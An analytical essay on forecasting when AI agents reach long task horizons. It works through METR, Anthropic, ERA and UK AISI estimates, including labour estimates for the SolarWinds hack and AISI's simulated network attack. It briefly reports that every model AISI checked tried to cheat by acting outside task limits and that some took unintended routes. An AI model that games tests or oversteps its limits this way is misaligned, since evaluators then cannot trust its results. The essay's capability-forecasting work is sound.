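The target stays at 167 hours in every rerun. If it could instead lie anywhere in a tenfold range centred on 167, from 53 to 528 hours, each end would be 1.66 doublings from the middle. That would move the date by about 12 months either way if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by about seven months if it doubles every four. With seven-month doubling, uncertainty about the target alone spreads the date from mid-2028 to mid-2030, as wide as the published interval. If both ranges are 80% intervals and their errors are independent, the combined interval spans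 about two years and nine months (our calculation).

Kwa and colleagues write that most of their uncertainty lies outside their analysis, in future changes in the trend and in differences between METR's tasks and real work. Developers have been training models to act as agents, which may explain the faster growth in horizons since 2024. That training could keep producing gains, or it could turn out to be a one-time gain. The computing power used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2 and may not be able to grow that fast again. However, AI systems that help with AI research would speed up progress. If horizons followed the 2024–2025 trend, the one-month date would move to around 2027, but Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

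### When one month stands for something else

METR has good reason not to put an error bar on the 167 hours, which is a fixed target for the time horizon to reach. A forecast of when a city's population will reach one million doesn't need a range for the million either. A fixed target also makes forecasts comparable, because two forecasters who use the same hours but get different dates must disagree about the trend or the starting point.

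This defence works only if the claim is about month-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month because they wanted to know when AI systems might produce large economic value or take catastrophic actions on their own. They give two reasons for thinking a month is about the right length, and each amounts to an estimate of the hours required.

One reason is that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn its way around a company as a new employee does. But the source cited for this gives onboarding times from a few weeks to more than a year. If we read that as 120 to 2,000 hours, the range is almost seventeenfold. By our calculation, this would spread the forecast date over more than two years at METR's doubling time, or 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

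The other reason comes from Richard Ngo's 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo defines a one-month AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. He argues that such a system would surpass people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues note in a footnote that their forecast does not concern this kind of system. They tested models only on software and research tasks, and succeeding at half of the month-long tasks is much easier than beating most experts at everything.

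As a forecast of when AI can automate research, the date could be too early or too late. Kwa and colleagues expect substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, well short of a month's 167 working hours. If 30 hours were enough, the date would come about 17 months earlier than the 167-hour date at METR's doubling time, or ten months earlier at four months per doubling (our calculation).

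But real research is messier than METR's tasks, which could make the date much later. Kwa and colleagues scored all but their shortest tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. By our calculation, going from 3.2 to 9 would therefore lower the success rate by 47 percentage points, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into almost none.

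That figure can't be taken literally, because it extends a straight line beyond any score in the data. The penalty may also be too large, because Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose equally for the messier and cleaner halves, by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. If that pattern continues, messy research will lag behind tidy software work by a steady interval, but nobody has measured that interval for month-long projects.

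The link to 167 hours is even weaker for "AI can carry out a takeover". Kwa and colleagues say only that they can't rule out catastrophic harm from a system with a one-month horizon. That makes one month a reason for concern, but it isn't an estimate of how many hours a takeover requires. A forecaster who uses the 2029 date for a takeover is assuming that it requires 167 hours, and that estimate needs a range like any other.

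The sentence people are most likely to quote from the paper is more careful than this. The abstract says that AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carry over to real software work. Five years from 2025 is 2030, near the late end of the interval. So although the paper uses a single figure for task hours and doesn't include their uncertainty in the date, its headline claim leaves some room for error and is limited to software.

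### Dates for a day, a week, a month and a year

A forecaster can also give dates for several task lengths and let readers choose the one they need. Malo, Yu and Qiu did this in *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI agents to build software they now buy. They extended METR's trend to a workday of 8 hours, a work-week of 40, a work-month of 167 and a work-year of 2,000. They fitted one line to leading models released since 2023, which gave a doubling time of 129 days, and a slower one to models released since 2019. Both fits exclude horizons above 16 hours, which METR considers unreliable.

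The best models had already passed eight hours by then. For longer tasks, the dates depend on the trend and the required success rate:

| Task length | Success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

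Readers who are unsure how many hours a project would take can use the table to find a range of dates. Someone who thinks it would take between a month and a year of work, and who needs 80% success, gets September 2028 to January 2030 on the faster trend, a range of 16 months. The slower trend gives August 2030 to August 2032, a range of 24 months. A single date for a month-long task would not show these ranges. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% on a month-long task adds 12 months on one trend and 21 on the other.

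Malo and colleagues put a band around each date by resampling the models 10,000 times, fitting a new line each time, and taking the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results. For a work-month at 50% success on the faster trend, the band runs ten months, from April 2027 to February 2028. They state that it reflects differences between the models and leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also leaves out uncertainty about the hours, since each target is fixed. By our calculation, a tenfold range of hours centred on 167 would give dates 14 months apart on the same line, from February 2027 to April 2028.

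Even the starting point matters at this scale. If we start from METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and keep the 129-day doubling time, models reach a work-month around May 2027 (our calculation). That is about four months earlier than the date in the table, because the model performed better than the fitted line predicts. Benjamin Todd's rough figure of 30 to 40 hours for November 2026, however, agrees well with the faster line, which reaches 40 hours in December 2026.

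Malo and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted a trend to the leading models released before coding agents appeared in February 2025 and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long. At four months per doubling, an error of that size makes a forecast more than seven months too late (our calculation). Resampling older models can't reveal a change of pace after their release.

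Kwa and colleagues at METR forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029. The faster trend in the newer paper gives September 2027, which is outside METR's 80% interval. Both papers count a month as 167 hours and use METR's measurements, so the gap of almost two years comes from newer models and from fitting the trend only to the period since 2023, not from task hours. METR had named a change in the trend as one of the two main things its interval left out.

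The fixed lengths in the newer paper could also be misused, so Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will stop buying software. A product combines many tasks and has to keep working after its release. In one of their examples, a group of developers using AI agents took 12 days to publish 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. In its own roadmaps, the group rates the typical application as about half ready for real work.

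The paper gives dates for four exact task lengths rather than for a range of hours, but a reader can build a range from those dates. Its abstract includes the doubling time and the warning about extrapolation but no date, so anyone who wants to quote a date has to read further.

### "Weeks" and "months"

Other forecasts don't give a number of hours. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a doubling time of about four months. It says that if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come into range in 2026, and tasks that take a person weeks could do so in 2027.

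"Weeks" could reasonably mean anything from two working weeks to eight, or 80 to 320 hours. That fourfold range is two doublings, or eight months at Anthropic's pace. Starting from the 12 hours that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the horizon would reach 80 hours around January 2027 and 320 hours around September 2027 (our calculation). The forecast holds across this range because it covers the whole of 2027, and both dates fall within that year. At 196.5 days per doubling, however, the horizon would reach 80 hours in July 2027 but would not reach 320 hours until August 2028, too late for the forecast.

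Anthropic describes the trend as one in the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", but the 12 hours match METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon is only about 70 minutes. A horizon that starts at 70 minutes and doubles every four months would reach "weeks" between February and October 2028, or about four months earlier on the most favourable of METR's alternative curves (our calculation). If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, most or all of these tasks would therefore come after 2027, even if the trend holds exactly.

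It would be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, because many short tasks can add up to years of work. In an example from the same article, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about 8,000 hours, far beyond "weeks", but it averages about ten hours per fix (our calculation), which is within the horizon METR had already measured.

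The other example is a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers worked on it for about a week, roughly 80 hours between them, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%. By one reading, AI had therefore finished a task at the short end of "weeks" two months before Anthropic published its forecast for 2027. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. One success is also weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed on other projects of that length.

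Anthropic says the trend could fail if the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, which flatten as they approach a limit, or if shortages of chips or electricity slow progress. It considers this unlikely because the capabilities it measures have not yet begun to level off. These caveats concern the pace of growth and don't specify how many hours Anthropic had in mind.

Anthropic gave no range for its forecast, so news coverage had none to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* kept the condition that the trend must hold, but shortened the forecast to "Weeks-long tasks could follow in 2027." This wording omits that task length is measured in human working time, so it could suggest that an AI system will work for weeks on end. The Next Web also reports that Claude Mythos Preview could "sustain work" for at least 16 hours, and Anthropic uses similar wording,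 but METR's 16 hours refer to human working time, not how long the model runs.

How much a word hides depends on the unit. Our calculation, with one plausible reading of each word, gives these spreads:

| Wording | Plausible reading | Hours | Spread at 4 months per doubling | Spread at 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Days" | two to four working days | 16 to 32 | 4 months | 6 months |
| "Weeks" | two to eight weeks | 80 to 320 | 8 months | 13 months |
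| "Months" | two to twelve months | 334 to 2,000 | 10 months | 17 months |
| "Days or weeks" | two days to eight weeks | 16 to 320 | 17 months | 28 months |

A vague task length matters little if the forecast date is equally vague. Kwa and colleagues claim, for example, that models will within a decade be able to do software tasks that take "days or weeks", even if the measurements are off by a factor of ten. If o3's true horizon in 2025 was 11 minutes instead of 110, and the tasks take 320 hours (the top of the range), then at METR's doubling time models would still reach that length in about six years (our calculation), well within the decade.

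A narrow forecast date can mislead when the task length is vague. In a forecast that AI will complete months-long research projects by the middle of a given year, the ambiguity of "months" alone makes the date uncertain by ten months, though it seems precise to within a few. If the forecaster meant two-month projects and a reader assumes year-long ones, the reader will expect AI to complete those almost a year too soon. Anthropic could have added a few words to avoid this, writing for example that, at 50% success, tasks of two working weeks might come into range in early 2027 and tasks of eight weeks by that autumn.

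## A cyberattack on the scale of SolarWinds

A forecaster who asks about a month of work has chosen the task's length, but a large cyberattack has no agreed length, so somebody has to estimate it. One of the few published attempts is *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a 2023 report from the ERA Fellowship, a mentored research programme. Its author thought discussions of AI systems hacking governments left out too much detail, and used real attacks by "advanced persistent threats" as a model. Advanced persistent threats are state-linked groups that break into networks and often stay for months.

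The main example is the SolarWinds hack. SolarWinds is an American company whose software helps organisations manage their computer networks. In 2020, intruders whom US officials linked to Russia hid malicious code in updates to this software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then went further into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

### From 1,000 engineers to 10,000 hours

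The ERA author starts from a claim made at a Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the hack. The claim came from the technology industry, and the author reasons that executives of breached companies had an incentive to exaggerate, so the estimate uses 200 people instead. The operation lasted 14 months, from a first test in October 2019 to its discovery in December 2020. Not everyone would have worked on it throughout, so the author assumes the equivalent of eight 40-hour weeks each:

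$$200 \text{ people} \times 8 \text{ weeks} \times 40 \text{ hours} = 64{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

According to a footnote, the 200 needs no further justification because the aim is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. No reason is given for the eight weeks.

A second estimate is for building the worldwide network of computers that such groups control, which can include more than 1,000 machines. The author estimates from intuition that this takes months to years and at least 10,000 hours of skilled work, or five work-years, which implies a small team. But the summary gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands of hours, which extends below 10,000.

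The author uses these two estimates to arrive at "a lower bound of 10,000 hours" for a whole attack on a high-value target. In the conclusion, the author raises the lower bound to tens of thousands of hours, but the worked examples use exactly 10,000 to calculate how long AI systems would take to carry out an attack. For example, a system working 100 times as fast as a person would need 100 hours.

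### Where the 1,000 came from

The author cites a story in The Guardian whose headline credits the figure to "tech executives". In the transcript of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, is the only one of the four executives who gives it. He had already told the television programme 60 Minutes that "certainly more than 1,000" engineers were involved, which TechRadar turned into the headline *SolarWinds hack was the work of thousands, says Microsoft*.

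Smith explained the method when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked how he knew. Microsoft estimated how many later break-ins there had been and how much work had gone into each. It then asked its threat hunters, the engineers who look for intruders, how many attackers they thought there were. Smith said that nobody Microsoft consulted had called the answer far off, and later described it as "our best estimate". He never said how long the 1,000 had worked, so converting the figure to hours requires another assumption. The ERA report assumes eight weeks.

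The other witnesses supported the idea of a large operation but gave no number. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security firm FireEye, said that many people had been involved. He also said the intruders had spent little time inside FireEye's own network, perhaps three hours one day and a couple more a week later. If they spent two or three hours a week on each of 100 victims for three months, that would be only about 3,000 hours (our calculation). This excludes the time they spent preparing the attack and reading what they stole, so it isn't an estimate of the total, but it shows that the number of victims doesn't by itself imply an enormous workload.

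The blog Errata Security (2021) disputed the estimate of 1,000 engineers at the time. Its writer, a veteran hacker and programmer, argued that copying software takes about ten times as much effort as creating it, because the original programmer can build whatever comes easily, while someone copying it has to match the result. Hackers also take whatever opportunities they find, and a lucky sequence of break-ins would be far harder to repeat than to carry out once. If Microsoft needed 1,000 engineers to reproduce the hack, the original probably took fewer than 100.

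The tenfold ratio is a rule of thumb, and the writer, relying on a journalist's tweet about the hearing, misread what Microsoft did. According to the transcript, Microsoft's engineers were guessing how many attackers there had been, not how many colleagues they would need to repeat the attack. But they had only the attackers' work to judge from, and presumably compared it with what their own teams could do. If so, part of the objection still holds.

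Microsoft also had a reason to emphasise the attackers' strength. ProPublica reported that the attackers had exploited a flaw that a Microsoft employee had already identified. The employee, frustrated by the company's inaction, left in August 2020. Smith told the senators that the technique had mattered in only 15% of the cases Microsoft investigated. This is a good reason to treat the estimate as one company's guess rather than a measurement, though it doesn't show that the estimate was inflated.

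### The range behind the lower bound

The disagreement about people and the missing information about time can be put in one table. The hours are our calculation, apart from the 64,000:

| People | Eight weeks each | Fourteen months each |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the ceiling suggested by Errata Security | 32,000 hours | 243,000 hours |
| 200, the ERA author's assumption | 64,000 hours | 485,000 hours |
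| 1,000, Microsoft's minimum | 320,000 hours | 2.4 million hours |

The largest figure is about 240 times the lower bound of 10,000 hours. That gap is 7.9 doublings, which would take 2.6 years if the time horizon doubles every four months and 4.3 years if it doubles every 196.5 days.

The ERA author wrote before METR published its trend and gave no date for when AI systems could carry out such an attack, so we calculated the dates here. We treat the hours as a task length and start from METR's 16-hour horizon for March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI systems would reach 10,000 hours in April 2029 and 2.4 million hours in December 2031. If it doubles every 196.5 days, they would reach 10,000 hours in March 2031 and 2.4 million in June 2035.

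The top of this range is an extreme, since it is unlikely that 1,000 people all worked full time for 14 months. Without the 10,000-hour and 2.4-million-hour figures, the range is still fifteenfold, from 32,000 to 485,000 hours. That spreads the date over 16 months on the faster trend and about two years on the slower one.

In reply to a reader's comment, the author later gave a range almost as wide as the full one. The reader had said that 10,000 hours seemed high, since the best programmers accomplish far more per hour than average ones and a badly chosen team can waste most of its time. The author agreed that an exceptional team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours and a weaker one hundreds of thousands, but added that a total in the hundreds seemed implausible. The remaining range, from 1,000 to several hundred thousand hours, spans more than two orders of magnitude. It appears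 only in the comments under the report, where few people who quote the 10,000 hours will see it.

A wide range of task hours matters even more for the author's purpose than for a forecast date, because the time an AI system needs for an attack rises in proportion to the hours, while the forecast date moves later only with their logarithm. By our calculation, 100 agents working at five times human speed, and doing nothing else, would finish 10,000 hours of work in 20 hours and 2.4 million hours of work in about 200 days. The author counts an attack of 1 to 100 days as feasible, so 20 hours is faster than that range and 200 days is too slow.

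### A team's hours or one person's

At 2,000 hours a year, 64,000 hours would take one person 32 years. The ERA author's estimate divides that work among 200 people, who each work 320 hours. A forecaster has to decide whether to compare the time horizon with the 64,000-hour total or with the 320 hours per person.

The choice alone changes the required hours by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. This moves the forecast date by about two and a half years if the doubling time is four months, and by more than four years if it is 196.5 days. The factor equals the size of the team, so with Microsoft's 1,000 engineers the gap would grow to 3.3 years at four months per doubling.

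The possible readings give these dates, again by our calculation from 16 hours in March 2026:

| Hours compared with the time horizon | Hours | At 4 months | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's share, eight weeks | 320 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One person for the full 14 months | 2,400 | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| The author's lower bound for the team | 10,000 | April 2029 | March 2031 |
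| The author's estimate for the team | 64,000 | March 2030 | August 2032 |
| 1,000 people for 14 months | 2.4 million | December 2031 | June 2035 |

If the right task length is one person's share of the work, the disputed figure of 1,000 engineers doesn't affect the forecast date, because adding people increases the total hours but leaves each person's share at eight weeks. The date then depends entirely on the eight-week figure, for which the author gave no reason.

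One argument for using one person's share is that AI developers can run many copies of a model at once. If 200 people can divide an attack among themselves, 200 agents might do the same, and none would have to do more than 320 hours of work. METR's definition also supports this approach. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, a lead researcher describes the time horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", meaning work done one step after another. The hours of 200 people working side by side are mostly not serial.

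Parts of the SolarWinds operation seem easy to divide. The intruders entered about 100 organisations, and one group could work on a company while another worked on a government agency. FireEye's investigation was divisible too. Mandia said that almost 100 people worked on it and spent thousands of hours before finding the source. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, each person averaged about 20 to 90 hours (our calculation).

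The ERA author also splits the total evenly among the agents and then adjusts for their speed. This calculation assumes that the agents can already plan and act over long periods as people do. The 10,000 hours therefore help to show how quickly capable agents could finish an attack. They were not meant to show how capable an agent has to be, which is what a time-horizon forecast is used to estimate.

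### What a team cannot divide

Some of the work probably can't be divided so neatly. Gruber (2021), a technology blogger, doubted that 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack because of the software engineer Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need instructions, and everyone spends more time keeping track of what the others are doing. Gruber admitted that he knew nothing about the details of the case, but said that a team small enough to fit in a car worried him more than one of 1,000 people.

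The hearing gives more direct evidence that the steps depended on each other. Mandia believed the attackers first made a short list of suppliers through which they could reach their targets. They then made a trial run at SolarWinds and took another four or five months to prepare the real attack. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the senators that what intruders find at one organisation often leads them to the next. Those planning the later break-ins could not have started with a complete list of tasks, because some tasks depended on discoveries not yet made.

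Someone also had to coordinate the whole plan. If one person did this full time from the first test to the discovery, the job took about 2,400 hours, even if everyone else worked for eight weeks. On the faster trend, using 2,400 hours would put the forecast date a year later than using the 320-hour share. The planning presumably began before the first test, which would make the job longer.

METR's data can't settle how well groups of agents would handle this. In the note, the researcher points out that all the tasks behind the time horizon are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system matches a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it does the person's entire job unaided. The researcher writes that there is "no right answer", because METR has no tasks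 in which a model works back and forth with a person.

The same problem affects the 320-hour share. A member of a hacking team can ask a colleague what a file means or whether to abandon a target. An agent might do better than METR's results imply if it had similar help, or worse if it had to coordinate with 199 others. The UK AI Security Institute has tested agents on simulated attacks in which many steps depend on earlier ones, but those attacks are much shorter.

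The forecast date also depends on how reliable agents must be. If an attack needed ten shares of 320 hours and all of them had to succeed, each would need a 93% chance of success for the whole attack to have a 50% chance. Suppose, as before, that the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's curve, agents would then need a 50% horizon of about 6,800 hours, which they would reach 18 months after a 320-hour horizon if horizons doubled every four months. If all 200 shares had to succeed, the required horizon would be about 230,000 hours, more than the team's total (our calculation).

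The second result extrapolates the curve far beyond anything METR can measure, and few attacks are that fragile. The SolarWinds intruders could have failed against many of their targets and still gathered a great deal from the rest. But the example shows why dividing a job into short pieces doesn't automatically make the forecast date earlier. Dividing helps most when the pieces are independent and failures do little damage to the overall job.

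We think the best number to compare with the time horizon is the longest stretch of work that one agent must complete without handing it over. Using the ERA author's inputs, this is probably between 320 and 2,400 hours, though the reliability problem could raise it. That range still spreads the forecast date over a year if the time horizon doubles every four months, and over 19 months if it doubles every 196.5 days. The team's total hours are more useful for estimating how many agents an attacker would need and what they would cost to run.

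### Other large operations

The ERA report includes one other labour estimate, for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It cites an estimate that ten highly skilled engineers would have needed two to three years to write the program. The author describes this as thousands to tens of thousands of hours. At 2,000 hours a year, it comes to 40,000 to 60,000, slightly less than the estimate for SolarWinds, but each engineer's share is far larger:

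| | People | Hours per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, the ERA author's estimate | 200 | 320 | 64,000 |
| Stuxnet, writing the program only | 10 | 4,000 to 6,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, AI systems could write a Stuxnet at most three months before they could carry out a SolarWinds hack, when the tasks are measured by total labour. When they are measured by each person's share of the labour, Stuxnet would come 15 to 17 months later than SolarWinds (our calculation). The second order fits the view of Errata Security's writer, who regarded Stuxnet as an incredible achievement because it had to reach one narrow target in one narrow way, while the SolarWinds intruders worked steadily and built on each lucky result.

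A much larger figure comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts the attackers an AI company might face into five levels. The highest level covers top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions. It allows for the equivalent of up to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. At just two years each, that is 4 million hours (our calculation). This is a ceiling for planning defences rather than an estimate of what any attack has taken, and it includes spies and people who break into buildings as well as hackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same five levels.

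RAND's definition has one advantage over the ERA summary, which is that it states the number of people and the time they spend separately, so a reader can calculate either the team's total or one person's share. The ERA author gives both inputs in the body of the report, but in the summary writes only that attacks usually take months to years of work by tens to hundreds of people, and then gives the figure of 10,000 hours.

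### A lower bound that doesn't limit the date

Judged by our three questions, the ERA report works better as a rough description of an attack than as the basis for a forecast. It gives the hours as a lower bound, with a wide range only in the comments. It doesn't forecast a date that the uncertainty could widen, but its calculations of how long an attack would take use a single figure from the bottom of the range. The sentence people are most likely to quote includes the words "lower bound" but not the warning that the author wanted only an order of magnitude.

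The low figure is partly deliberate. The author acknowledges that the hours are those of trained hackers, and that an AI system with ordinary human skills would need more. Ignoring this difference gives what the author calls a worst case, which is reasonable when deciding whether a threat deserves attention.

A forecaster who uses the 10,000 hours to find the earliest possible date would get April 2029 on the faster trend. The author's estimate of 320 hours per person gives August 2027. The 10,000 hours are a lower bound on the whole team's work, and AI systems may be able to divide that work long before any one of them could do it alone.

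## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

Nobody can check the SolarWinds estimates by timing a second operation, but a smaller, artificial attack allows a limited check because its designers estimated the working hours before any AI system had completed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The AI agent works without human help, and AISI counts the steps it finishes.

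### Fourteen hours, then twenty

AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need to complete the attack. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, attributes the first, approximately 14 hours, to a paper that covers models older than Claude Mythos Preview. Another blogger, thinkingaides, quotes the relevant passage in *Security Jujitsu*. AISI had estimated the human effort for each step and added up these estimates to express progress on unfinished attacks in hours of human work. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 22 steps, worth about 6 of the 14 hours. The 14 hours are presumably the sum over all 32 steps. thinkingaides also notes that, according to the paper, nobody had measured the human times exactly.

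The second estimate, 20 hours, appears in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, which refers readers to the paper for details but doesn't mention the 14-hour estimate or explain the increase. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated the figure as "roughly 20 hours". Words such as "approximately" and "roughly" are the only sign of uncertainty around either estimate.

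Increasing the task length from 14 to 20 hours adds half a doubling. By our calculation, that delays a forecast by two months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and by a little over three months if it doubles every 196.5 days.

The revision matters more for costs, which rise in proportion to the hours. Bowley estimated that a successful attack by Claude Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of an expert's time, and concluded that the expert was cheaper. Twenty hours at the same rates would cost $2,500 to $3,800 (our calculation), about the same as the model's attack.

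### How errors in the steps add up

Splitting a job into 32 steps makes the total more accurate only if the errors in the steps are unrelated. Suppose the steps are equally long, each estimate has a standard error equal to a fraction *r* of the step's length, and the errors of any two steps have a correlation of *ρ*. For *n* steps, the relative error of the total is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}$$

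If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the error in the total shrinks by a factor of the square root of 32, or 5.7. A total of 14 hours is then uncertain by 1.2 hours if each step is uncertain by 50%. If all the errors are shared, *ρ* is one and the total is uncertain by 7 hours, so splitting the job into steps doesn't reduce the error. Even a correlation of one quarter leaves an error of 3.7 hours (our calculation).

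The estimates for the steps are likely to share errors, because an estimator who pictures too fast an expert will do so at every step. A list of steps also leaves out the time someone new to the network would spend on dead ends, because the list already gives the right order. METR's contractors lost much of their time this way when working on unfamiliar code.

The size of the revision also points to a shared cause. If the errors were independent and about 50% each, an increase of six hours would be more than four standard deviations. AISI may have changed an assumption that affected most of the steps, or it may have revised only the longest ones. The last ten steps account for about 8 of the 14 hours, so raising those by 75% would add the six hours.

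Adding up the typical (median) time for each step can underestimate the total even when every step estimate is sound, because overruns add more time than quick successes save. If each step has a tenfold lognormal range, its mean is 1.5 times its median, so a job whose medians add up to 14 hours would take 21 hours on average (our calculation). The 21-hour average is close to AISI's second figure, though this may be a coincidence.

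### Checking the date

We can now ask when a forecaster would have expected an AI system to complete the attack. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Extending the trend from there gives these dates (our calculation):

| Estimated hours | At 4 months per doubling | At 196.5 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2, a tenth of AISI's later figure | March 2025 | September 2024 |
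| 14, AISI's first figure | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| 20, AISI's later figure | May 2026 | end of June 2026 |
| 200, ten times AISI's later figure | June 2027 | April 2028 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack and averaged 16 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten, up from two in its first test, which The Decoder described in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

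The success rate therefore seems to have passed 50% between the April and May results, a month or two after the date forecast from an estimate of 14 hours and almost exactly on the date forecast from 20. An estimate of 200 hours would have put the date more than a year too late, and an estimate of two hours would have put it a year too early.

Ten attempts are too few to date the crossing precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88% (95% intervals, our calculation). The check can't distinguish 14 hours from 20. It also barely tests the trend, because from a start at 12 hours, the dates for reaching a 20-hour task under the faster and slower doubling times differ by less than two months.

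### Why the agreement is weak evidence

We constructed this check after the results were known, and a forecaster could have made some of its choices differently. Only the 14-hour estimate clearly predates the results. The 20-hour estimate, which fit best, was published in the same article that reported the first successful attack, so it wasn't available to anyone making a forecast beforehand.

The starting horizon is also a choice, because METR's 12 hours come from a suite made up mostly of software tasks, while the simulation is a network attack. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The study estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of 5.7 months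 since 2024.

A forecaster who started from those figures would have expected AI to complete the attack in February 2027 if it takes a human 14 hours, or in May 2027 if it takes 20. Both dates are about a year later than AI actually completed it. Working backwards from the actual date, the same figures would suggest that the attack takes a human only about four hours and that AISI overestimated it fivefold (our calculation). Whether the 20-hour estimate looks accurate or badly wrong therefore depends on the starting horizon.

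Computing budgets probably explain much of the difference. Lyptus let each model use two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, whereas AISI allowed 100 million per attempt at the simulation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million. In AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. This sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings, or 11 months of progress at four months per doubling (our calculation).

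A fixed token budget also makes failing the test weaker evidence than passing it. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many. If a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, a 200-hour attack would need 150 to 300 million (our calculation), which is more than AISI's limit. A model capable of the longer attack might therefore have run out of tokens and failed.

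A single task is a poor test of a trend, even with a generous budget. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a success rate of 42% to 48% on tasks of 14 to 20 hours. At those rates, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in 200 times (our calculation), yet the model failed all ten attempts. This is probably because the curve averages over many tasks, and a model nearly always completes some tasks of a given length but never completes others. AISI similarly observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that they find hard. AI could therefore first complete a task a year before or after the predicted date, even if the estimate of the task's length was correct.

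AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, and the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The estimated hours are for the same undefended attack, so comparing them with the models' successes is fair, but neither includes the work of staying hidden.

Models also may not do all the work counted in the hour estimates. In a separate study of its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat by acting outside the task's limits. In a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial system, some models found real routes that its designers had not intended, according to thinkingaides. If a model skips several steps, the sum of the step estimates overstates the length of the task it completed.

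### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The institute also measures how fast cyber capabilities grow, using only its shorter tasks because it had just two simulated networks when it made these estimates. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, at 80% success, for models since late 2024.

For a task whose hours are uncertain by a factor of ten, that revision narrows the range of forecast dates from 27 months to 16 (our calculation). The forecast would appear more precise after one winter, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about the task.

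| Doubling time | Basis | Spread from a tenfold range of hours | Delay from revising 14 hours to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 27 months | 4 months |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 19 months | 3 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 16 months | 2.4 months |
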